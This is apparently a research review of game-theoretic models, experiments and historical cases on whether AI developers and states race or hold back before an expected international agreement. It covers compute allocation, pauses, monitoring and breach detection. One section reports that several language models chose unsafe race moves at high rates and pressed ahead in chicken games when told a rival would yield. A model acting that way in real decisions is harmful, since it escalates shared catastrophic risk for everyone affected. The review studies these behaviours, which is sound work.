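Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, calls for an American-Chinese agreement in 2029 and a pause in 2035. If the agreement divided computing power according to how much each country had at the time, both would gain by building up before 2029. If it left the terms of the pause for later, both would have six more years to prepare for the pause. Setting limits in 2029 for the whole period would remove the incentive to prepare during those six years, and dividing computing power according to what each country had at an earlier date would weaken the incentive to build up before 2029.

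The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would require safety audits for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and states would have to pause development of any model whose risk was unacceptable. It would give nobody an allowance based on size. But developers could keep using all their chips as long as their models passed the audits, so a large stock of chips would keep most of its value.

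A developer might benefit in two ways from having a stronger model when the agreement is signed. If the audits applied only to new development, a model finished before signing would escape them. A stronger model could also influence the threshold, which national AI safety institutes would set and revise. The proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. If the institutes set the threshold just above the largest existing models, a developer could raise it by training a larger one first. This would not work if the institutes based the threshold on risk alone.

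A conditional treaty can reward safety research, unlike one that requires the most restraint from whichever developer loses least by holding back. Suppose a model is worth 5 if it passes its audit and nothing if it fails, and research costing 1 raises its chance of passing from 50 to 80 per cent. The research then raises the model's expected value by 1.5, which is more than it costs. A developer that expected such a treaty might start the research early.

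However, the treaty rewards passing the audit, which is not the same as being safe. Scholefield and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the UK's AI safety institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Developers might therefore prepare by learning to do well in tests that miss important dangers. The treaty would also require audits of companies' security and risk management. Other high-risk industries already use such audits, and they may be harder to satisfy by preparing a single model for a test.

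## When rivals hold back

The terms in the last section restrain developers only if someone can detect and punish a breach. Developers might also hold back without an enforceable deal if each would rather go slowly and expects the others to do the same. In the main example, developers used their systems without limits if the talks failed. If they would show some restraint anyway, the surplus from a deal would be smaller, and they would usually have less reason to build up for the talks.

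### Racing and pacing without a deal

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate g, which is below full speed and outside either firm's control. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms pause, the danger continues until safety catches up.

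A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. (Here α does not represent bargaining power.) Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, tied firms race up to the safe level and then advance only as fast as safety improves. If they are slightly above the safe level, they pause. If one firm is ahead, the laggard races to catch up, while the leader may keep racing for a while before it pauses.

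The comparison is simplest if the hazard, meaning the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, has the same value λ at any distance above the safe level. If firms discount future profit at a rate r, then for each unit of current profit

value of pacing together = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

value of racing together = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

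With g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.1, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster a year. If r is 0.3 and the hazard is 0.15, pacing is worth 5 to each firm and racing 4.

This is not enough to predict what the firms will do, because neither can bring about joint pacing alone. Suppose the leader expects its rival to race regardless. For each unit of time that the leader paces at the safe level, it gives up 1 − g units of capability, which lowers its later profits by a fraction of about α(1 − g). In return, it avoids the hazard λ for that time. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example. The cutoff for joint pacing is lower because a firm that slows down together with its rival loses α from its own slower progress but gains β from the rival's.

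These two cutoffs separate three regions:

- Below 0.1, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. Either firm would do better by racing, whatever the other did.
- Between 0.1 and 0.25, both racing and pacing are stable. Both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Above 0.25, pacing is stable and racing is not.

A higher β lowers the first cutoff but does not change the second. If β were 0.45, the middle region would run from 0.025 to 0.25. Firms that harm each other more by advancing therefore have more to gain from joint restraint, but whether they achieve it depends more often on what they expect of each other.

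The same regions appear when the hazard grows with distance from the safe level. For this case, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing from the safe level equally valuable. In one of their examples from the middle region, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The leading firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it waits for the rival before racing on, and 0.3448 if it races at once.

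Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, they would fall to 0.04 and 0.10, and at a hazard of 0.15 pacing would be stable but racing would not. This is more encouraging than the model of Stafford and colleagues, in which better safety research could lead states to use more powerful and more dangerous systems. Even so, if the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. Patience also favours pacing in that case, because the greatest dangers of a race come late, but it doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant.

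The three regions assume that firms respond only to current capabilities and safety. Firms that remember past behaviour can threaten to race forever after any departure from pacing. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer it to joint racing. If r + λ is less than α, as in the example with a hazard of 0.15, firms with memory can also cooperate by taking turns at risky development. Both can earn more this way than by pacing, so cooperation between firms need not make everyone else safe.

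For a developer preparing for talks, the starting level of capabilities matters as much as the hazard. If capabilities are far enough above the safe level, both firms prefer to keep racing, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them in danger while they waited. The table shows how long the two firms in the example could race from the safe level before reaching this point.

| Hazard above the safe level (per year) | Stable patterns | Longest race after which both would still pause |
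|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing | None |
| 0.11 | Racing and pacing | 3 months |
| 0.15 | Racing and pacing | 12 months |
| 0.20 | Racing and pacing | 19 months |
| 0.30 | Pacing | 28 months |

With a hazard of 0.15, a year of racing for a better position in the talks would make voluntary pacing unattractive to both firms. If the talks then failed, neither firm would hold back, although both would have done so a year earlier.

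### What each firm can see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. In practice, companies develop models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that stops pacing can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races afterwards.

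In the example, with a hazard of 0.15, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 22 months. With a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, it can survive a lag of only about four months. Once the hazard reaches 0.25, pacing can survive any lag. However, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard. These figures probably make secrecy look better than it is, since a real internal model can cause harm before its release.

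Firms in the middle region may therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, who are outside experts that follow a company's unreleased work. They name METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as a possible example. But openness has a drawback for a developer that wants to bargain from strength, because the hidden progress that makes pacing fragile could also give it a surprise advantage in the talks.

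*Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model of firms that can never restart once they stop, shows that faster news does not always help. Both firms stop if monitoring is instant. If news of a rival's stop arrives very slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. With quicker news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would prefer to stop second.

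The result also depends on trust. Suppose both firms would gain from stopping immediately, but each thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops. With low trust, they always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In the intermediate case, better monitoring can do harm because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, instead of stopping first. If monitoring becomes faster still, the firms stop early again.

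### The argument that shared ruin deters nobody

In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, a greater danger makes restraint easier. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a disaster that would hit everyone has no deterrent effect, however large. In Tan's model, two states race to deploy AGI first. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both states lose D.

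payoff from deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

payoff from letting the rival deploy = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state deploys first or lets its rival deploy, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose π is 0.8, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 500, and the winner takes everything. Deploying first gives −30 and letting the rival deploy gives −100, so each state prefers to go first even though it expects a loss. If D were 5,000, the payoffs would be −930 and −1,000, and the advantage of going first would still be 70.

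Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, going first is better than coming second once V exceeds 12.5. But a state that goes first breaks even only when V reaches 137.5, and the two states together gain only when V exceeds 262.5. The incentive to go first is stronger if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If a state believed that its rival's system had only a 75 per cent chance of being safe, the advantage of going first would rise from 70 to 95. A state with that belief hurries more when the possible disaster is larger.

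All this assumes that the rival will deploy if the state does not. In the basic model, Tan also assumes that the rival's system is just as dangerous. Waiting then cannot prevent or delay the disaster, and the comparison leaves out the case in which neither deploys. Tan explicitly assumes that the rival will deploy, on the grounds that the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

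A larger disaster does favour restraint if the rival might also wait. Suppose we change the example so that when one state waits, the other also waits with probability q, and each gets 0 if both wait. When D is 500, waiting is now worth −100 × (1 − q), which is better than −30 if q is above 0.7. When D is 5,000, q needs to be only a little above 0.07.

Tan therefore disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about how rivals behave and how much time they have to react. Tan's assumption is most plausible just before deployment, when a state may have no time to see whether its rival will wait. It is less plausible for a build-up over several years that rivals can watch. A developer that accepted the assumption early on would see no point in holding back before the talks, and by racing it would give its rivals a reason to accept it too.

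An expected agreement could still reduce the rush to deploy if it promised the follower part of the prize. In the example, a share of about 48 per cent would remove the incentive to deploy before V reached 262.5. Tan also considers having developers deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified system. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to have the same effect, which Tan accepts is impossible if D is global ruin. Smaller deposits would still weaken the incentive.

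In Tan's account, monitoring has mixed effects. A leader with good evidence that its rival is far from deployment can take its time, but a laggard that sees evidence its rival is nearly ready may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how a rival would respond. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause for maximum safety. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses may still win, and if it does, there is no risk of losing control.

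A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs each state C, measured against the value of a safe win. The result is one of four strategic worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, pausing is the only stable choice for both.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and both states prefer the pause.
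- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

How bad a disaster would be and how far apart the states are in capability determine which world they are in. The table uses the formulas of Roussel and colleagues for a race in which the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure how capability translates into victory. If both states behave the same way, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.2 gives it an 88 per cent chance.

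| Leader's advantage | Preemption if C is | Trust if C is | Subversion if C is | Safe Harmony if C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The Trust world resembles the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The prospect of shared ruin still affects a state's choice here, because a careful state can still win and prevent the disaster. If C is high enough, a state will pause even when it knows its rival is racing.

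The effect of building a lead before talks depends on how bad a disaster would be (C). If C is 2, equal states can sustain a joint pause if they trust each other. A lead of 0.1 rules this out, because the laggard then races whatever the leader does. If C is 5, the same lead makes a joint pause the only stable result. A developer therefore could not tell whether building a lead would help or prevent a later pause without knowing how bad its rival thought a disaster would be.

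A pause also becomes easier when W is lower or when there is more uncertainty about who would win. When W falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower limit of the Trust world for equal states falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect on that limit and also lowers the limit of Safe Harmony from 8.9 to 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control as very harmful. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence is indirect, because a government can sign a declaration or set up an institute without believing that a disaster would harm it several times as much as winning would benefit it. The model also has only one round of choices, so neither state can pause first and see what the other does.

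### An agreement with inspections

The states in that model cannot inspect each other or punish a breach. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* includes both inspection and punishment. A leading state and a follower agree to stop capability research while continuing safety research. Either may secretly resume capability research, and inspectors may not notice in time.

The response window is the time a state has to react to such a breach before it is too late. For a breach by the follower, Gan measures it as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. In his illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it advances mostly by copying the leader at first and has less left to copy as the gap closes.

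The payoffs in the example, which Gan chose and did not estimate, are the same for both states:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Advancing while the other stays paused | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Staying paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors discover a breach in time, the other state restarts and both get 1.0. The example assumes that restarting is immediate. It also assumes that the other state prefers 1.0 to the 0.6 it would get by waiting, because otherwise its threat to restart would not be credible.

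Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter a breach. If inspectors would discover one at an average rate of m per month and the window is w months, they succeed in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A state is willing to comply when

m ≥ 0.383 / w

where 0.383 is ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)], which measures how tempting a breach is. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. Inspectors then have only a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breach in time, but that makes its expected payoff 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying.

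Both states must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, but monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27m, so neither will sign if m is above 0.056. When the response window is 6.89 months, deterring a breach requires this maximum level of monitoring. With a shorter window, the states could still deter a breach, but only with more monitoring than they would accept.

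Even with the most monitoring either state would pay for, a breach at the start of the pause has a 51 per cent chance of success. That much monitoring may be enough for a government that cares only about its average payoff. A government that would accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of being overtaken would need about three and a half times as much.

### Why the window shrinks

The two states freeze their capability during the pause, but in Gan's scenario their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The later a state breaks the agreement, the more chips it has for secret research and the faster it catches up. The response window therefore shrinks even though the visible gap between the states stays the same.

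| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Each state's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter a breach would leave the states worse off than racing, which gives each a payoff of 1.0. Gan finds that halving the cost of monitoring extends support for the agreement through month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret advance to succeed. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, support ends after month 10.9.

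States can also prolong the pause by committing to the same safety research and letting inspectors check it. In the example, this reduces the risk of disaster during joint restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. A breach is then less tempting and the states are willing to pay for more monitoring, so support lasts through month 25.5. For a five-year pause like the one in Plan A, the states would probably need several such measures or a limit on the growth of computing power.

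More danger does not always strengthen the agreement. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with the scenario's own, a race from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and support for the agreement ends after month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the pause is worth less and support ends almost at once. In all of these cases, both states may still race despite monitoring if each expects the other to.

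### Rivals of nearly equal strength

The 12-month window exists because the follower starts behind and relies on copying. A follower with as much computing power as the leader does not need to copy. If it is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost of monitoring, no agreement is possible even on the first day, but one can start if that cost is halved.

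An agreement is harder still to sustain between rivals with equal capability. Any secret advance immediately puts one state ahead, and if any lead were enough to win, no finite amount of monitoring would deter such advances. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to win. If it must equal 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement has support through month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the agreement never has support.

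A temporary lead might well decide nothing. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader still completes the most advanced system first, at month 39.6, because it has much more computing power for its own research. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The results assume that the follower could use a short lead before anyone finished, for instance to gain a military or political advantage.

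### Building up before the inspections start

Gan does not solve for how much each state would invest before or during the agreement. Computing power grows at a fixed rate in the model, and the payoffs do not depend on it. The model therefore cannot show whether an expected agreement makes states build more, but it can show how building more would affect the agreement.

Suppose the follower doubles its computing power just before signing and everything else stays the same. In Gan's scenario, this amounts to six months of growth, so the agreement starts as if it were already six months old. The response window falls from 12 months to 10.3, each state's payoff falls from 1.64 to 1.49, and support ends after month 12.9 instead of 18.9. The follower gains nothing from the extra chips as long as both states comply. In the bargaining examples, it would have gained because a stronger position brought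 a larger side payment. A follower that expected such a payment might build up its computing power and leave less time for the agreement to work.

What the leader builds matters. A more capable model lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up. If the follower has equal computing power and cannot copy, the leader needs a lead of at least 11.6 months for the agreement to start. If the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power, a lead of 4.9 months is enough. But if a build-up makes the leader more likely to win a race, the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat. When the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50 to 55 per cent, support ends after month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

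Monitoring may also become harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement takes effect, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, inspectors would probably have to stay on site continuously wherever chips kept running, until better technology exists. Destroying chips would make a secret project take longer if algorithms did not improve, but the draft does not call for this, on the view that tracking chips is feasible.

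Inspectors would have to do more than look for hidden chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking limits on research. Some would help find covert projects, while others would monitor declared organisations, check how owners use declared chips or keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. In Gan's example, a build-up that doubled the cost of such checks would make an agreement impossible, and inspection tools that halved the cost would add almost 13 months of support.

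## Experiments with people and language models

In the models so far, developers know their own interests and act on them. Experiments can test whether people do this by having students or online volunteers play games for small sums. These players are a poor substitute for the heads of AI companies, but an experimenter can set their incentives exactly and change one rule at a time.

### A race between two people

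Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. Each earned 1 point if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part, and players who tied shared the prize.

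Players who finished first, alone or tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had made unsafe moves, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

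Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison of the 60 and 90 per cent groups and found no difference between them. A separate gambling task, which measured each person's taste for risk, did not predict choices in the race. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its participants played unsafe significantly more often than those in the other two groups. However, 69 per cent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, and the difference is no longer significant after controlling for nationality and other personal characteristics.

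The prize helps explain why people took so many risks. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules. Two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points, with a setback risk of only 10 per cent even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. But if both always play unsafe at that maximum, each can expect only about 7 points. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the slightest lead wins the whole prize, so players have a strong incentive to take a small risk.

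The best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe as if the opponent had played safe. This fits the models in which each side's restraint depends on what it expects of the other.

The evidence that players take more risk when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risk. But this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis included the participant's first move. For participants who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed. A simpler analysis, which estimated a single effect of position across all situations, showed no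 tendency for players who were behind to take more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and caution that they may not be causal.

### When the risk falls on the risk-taker

In this race, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Players cannot use brinkmanship, which means gaining concessions by making a rival fear a shared disaster. They also cannot free-ride, because they bear all the losses from their own setbacks. Self-interested players should therefore be more careful here than in a race where one careless winner could ruin everyone. People who would gamble with their own earnings but not with other people's might be less careful here.

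The rules also let a player who finishes behind keep the points from each round, however many risks that player took, so taking risks to catch up is dangerous only if the player succeeds. In the real race, a developer that is behind could still cause an accident that harms everyone. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how willing lagging developers would be to take risks, at least if they care about such accidents.

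The players also had no future agreement to anticipate. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments study commitments and a coordinated slowdown.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same game. Each model played both sides of a race, and the analysis compares the first five rounds of 60 players per model with those of 340 people.

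| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

The people varied much more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. They found all eleven among the people, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. The people largely ignored the maximum risk, but Claude Opus 5 responded strongly to it, playing unsafe almost every time when the maximum was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

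Changing a short description of the company's executive from the most cautious version to the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a developer or government asked a language model for advice during a race, the advice might therefore depend more on the wording of the request than on the strategic situation.

The study also includes races with three, four and five companies, but only for two small OpenAI models.

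| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model shows a steady trend as the number of companies grows. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe far more often in these races than in the two-company game, but the two sets of races were not designed for comparison. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races. The results cannot settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, a question on which the theoretical models' predictions differ.

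GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 33 per cent of its decisions when it was last, but in 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, the other model, the rates were nearly the same, at 87 and 84 per cent.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the race. A model like that could choose an unsafe move without weighing the risk.

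### Chicken and arms races

In a game of chicken, each side wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does. The earlier example of two developers with incompatible commitments has this form. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does worst by holding back when the other does not.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 written scenarios based on these and other simple games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Each model played against itself. Both sides cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 77 per cent of the games of chicken, so the prospect of mutual disaster in chicken seems to have encouraged restraint. But the models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the rate was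 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Some attempts to help the models cooperate had the opposite effect. In games of chicken, both sides refused to give way in 6 per cent of the original cases. This rose to 26 per cent when the instructions described an exchange of messages beforehand, and to 38 per cent when they described a contract. Cobben and colleagues explain that models often pressed ahead when told the other side would give way. An expected agreement could do similar harm if each developer took it as a sign its rival would back down. However, an enforced contract might stop a developer from breaking it, while a contract described in a prompt cannot stop a model. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides worked much better, raising the share of choices that were best for the two sides together by 31 percentage points across all the games.

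### Preparing to bargain

Unlike the games so far, the laboratory experiment in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) included bargaining over how to divide a gain. Participants chose between production and protection before they bargained. If they failed to agree, the winner of a contest took everything. Clarke and Sopher varied the participants' starting resources and the rule for deciding the contest's winner.

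Most participants invested too much in preparing for disagreement, and many then compromised even when a conflict would have paid them more. This is the closest experimental support for the bargaining motive. *Strategic Investments in Bargaining Positions* similarly shows in theory that parties invest too much when doing so strengthens their threats but leaves them less to share, which is the reverse of hold-up. In the experiment, however, the harm from preparing was mostly lost production, whereas an AI build-up could also endanger people who have no part in the talks.

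Preparation can also offend the other side. Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, studied a seller who could pay for a better alternative before bargaining with a buyer. The seller would gain from this if both cared only about money, but they point out that the investment may make the buyer less generous. *Think twice before trying to get the upper hand*, a Macquarie University press release on the research, warns that a small improvement in position can damage a business relationship without raising profits.

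Slight resentment would be enough to make such an investment pointless. In the first example, A nets 6.2 instead of 6 by improving its disagreement payoff, but this gain disappears if B is annoyed and concedes only 43 per cent of the surplus instead of half. The risk of resentment might restrain a developer whose build-up was plainly aimed at the talks, but a developer could usually say that it needed the chips for its customers.

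Resentment can also make a breakdown in talks more dangerous. In an experiment reported in *Prospect theory, fairness, and the escalation of conflict at negotiation impasse* (Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti, 2019), the party that was worse off when talks failed could escalate the conflict. Escalation was costly for both sides, and chance decided the winner. Participants escalated more often when the outcome was riskier, as Miettinen and colleagues had predicted from a model in which people who have less than the other side become more willing to gamble. A developer that fell behind before the talks might therefore be harder to deter than its expected losses suggest.

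### Avoiding a shared catastrophe

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether people would pay to prevent a disaster that would affect them all. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15.

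Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. The others knew only the range the required number would fall in, and a random draw picked the number at the end. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge.

Barrett and Dannenberg calculated in advance how much uncertainty would destroy cooperation. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 that comes back. If the group is on course to reach the top of the range, one missing chip raises the probability of disaster by 1 divided by the width of the range. Buying that chip is therefore worthwhile only if

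15 / width of the range ≥ 0.95

or a width of at most 15.8 chips. With a range of 10 chips, the last chip saves its buyer €1.50 in expected losses, but with a range of 20 it saves only €0.75.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
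| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the three wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance at all, and that was 7 per cent. Yet all of these groups would have done far better by cooperating. With a range of 140 to 160, each student would have earned €32 if everyone had bought 16 chips, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any. (Both figures include €20 that the students could not spend on chips.)

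An earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), found that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not have this effect. For AI developers, agreeing on the level of capability at which a catastrophe becomes likely may therefore matter more than agreeing on how bad it would be. That level is very uncertain, but an uncertain threshold seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more when they know that some threshold exists.

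The pledges suggest that an announced agreement may have little effect if keeping it is against the parties' interests. But the students were paying to reduce an existing danger. They could not increase it, and the rules gave no one a larger share for having been reckless beforehand.

### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments lets people build up a shared danger while they expect to negotiate a limit on it. An experimenter could do this by turning the earlier model into a game. Players would build capacity that earned them money, then use it in a way that harmed their whole group. The experimenter would randomly assign each group to one of four conditions.

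| Condition | When players negotiate |
|---|---|
| Immediate deal | Before they build, on both capacity and use |
| No deal | Never, and they know this |
| Expected deal | After they build, on use only, and they know this beforehand |
| Surprise deal | After they build, on use only, without having heard about it beforehand |

The main comparison is between the expected deal and no deal, since any extra building under the expected deal would come from the prospect of talks. Comparing the expected deal with the immediate one would measure how much players lose in total through delay. Comparing it with the surprise deal would measure how much of the benefit they lose by preparing. In some groups, the experimenter could also hide each player's capacity from the others, much as *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection* varies whether participants learn what others spent before bargaining.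 If players built more only when rivals could see it, that would suggest they were trying to influence those rivals.

Groups of four would be better than pairs, because in the main example expecting a deal increases each developer's capacity three times as much with four developers as with two. If individual choices of capacity had a standard deviation of 0.2, an experiment would need about 1,200 people in each condition with pairs, but only about 140 with groups of four, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of expecting a deal. The experimenter could then repeat the test with harm that rises in proportion to use, where the theory predicts that expecting a deal does not change how much four players build.

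## What parties did before earlier treaties and limits

Some governments and companies have had time to build up before a limit they expected, which is roughly the position the proposed experiment would create. Their reasons for building up differ. In a bargaining build-up, a party acquires ships, weapons or a record of past use to get better terms, as a developer would by buying chips to negotiate a larger share. In deadline use, a party does something now because a limit will soon forbid it, as a developer would by rushing to finish a training run before a ban.

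A fixed allowance removes the motive to build up for bargaining leverage, but it may do little to discourage parties from using what they can before the deadline, because they benefit from that even if nobody notices.

Two of the five cases, the Washington Naval Conference and the US–Soviet arms talks, were negotiations. The American laws on endangered species and acid rain imposed rules on landowners and power companies. Some fishing quotas have been negotiated and others imposed.

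### Unfinished battleships

On 12 November 1921, President Warren Harding opened a naval conference in Washington. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, then proposed that Britain, the United States and Japan build no capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years and scrap all those under construction (Hughes 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). The Spectator (1921) reported that the three countries would scrap 66 ships, leaving Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. The American and British fleets could each have 500,000 tons and the Japanese fleet 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

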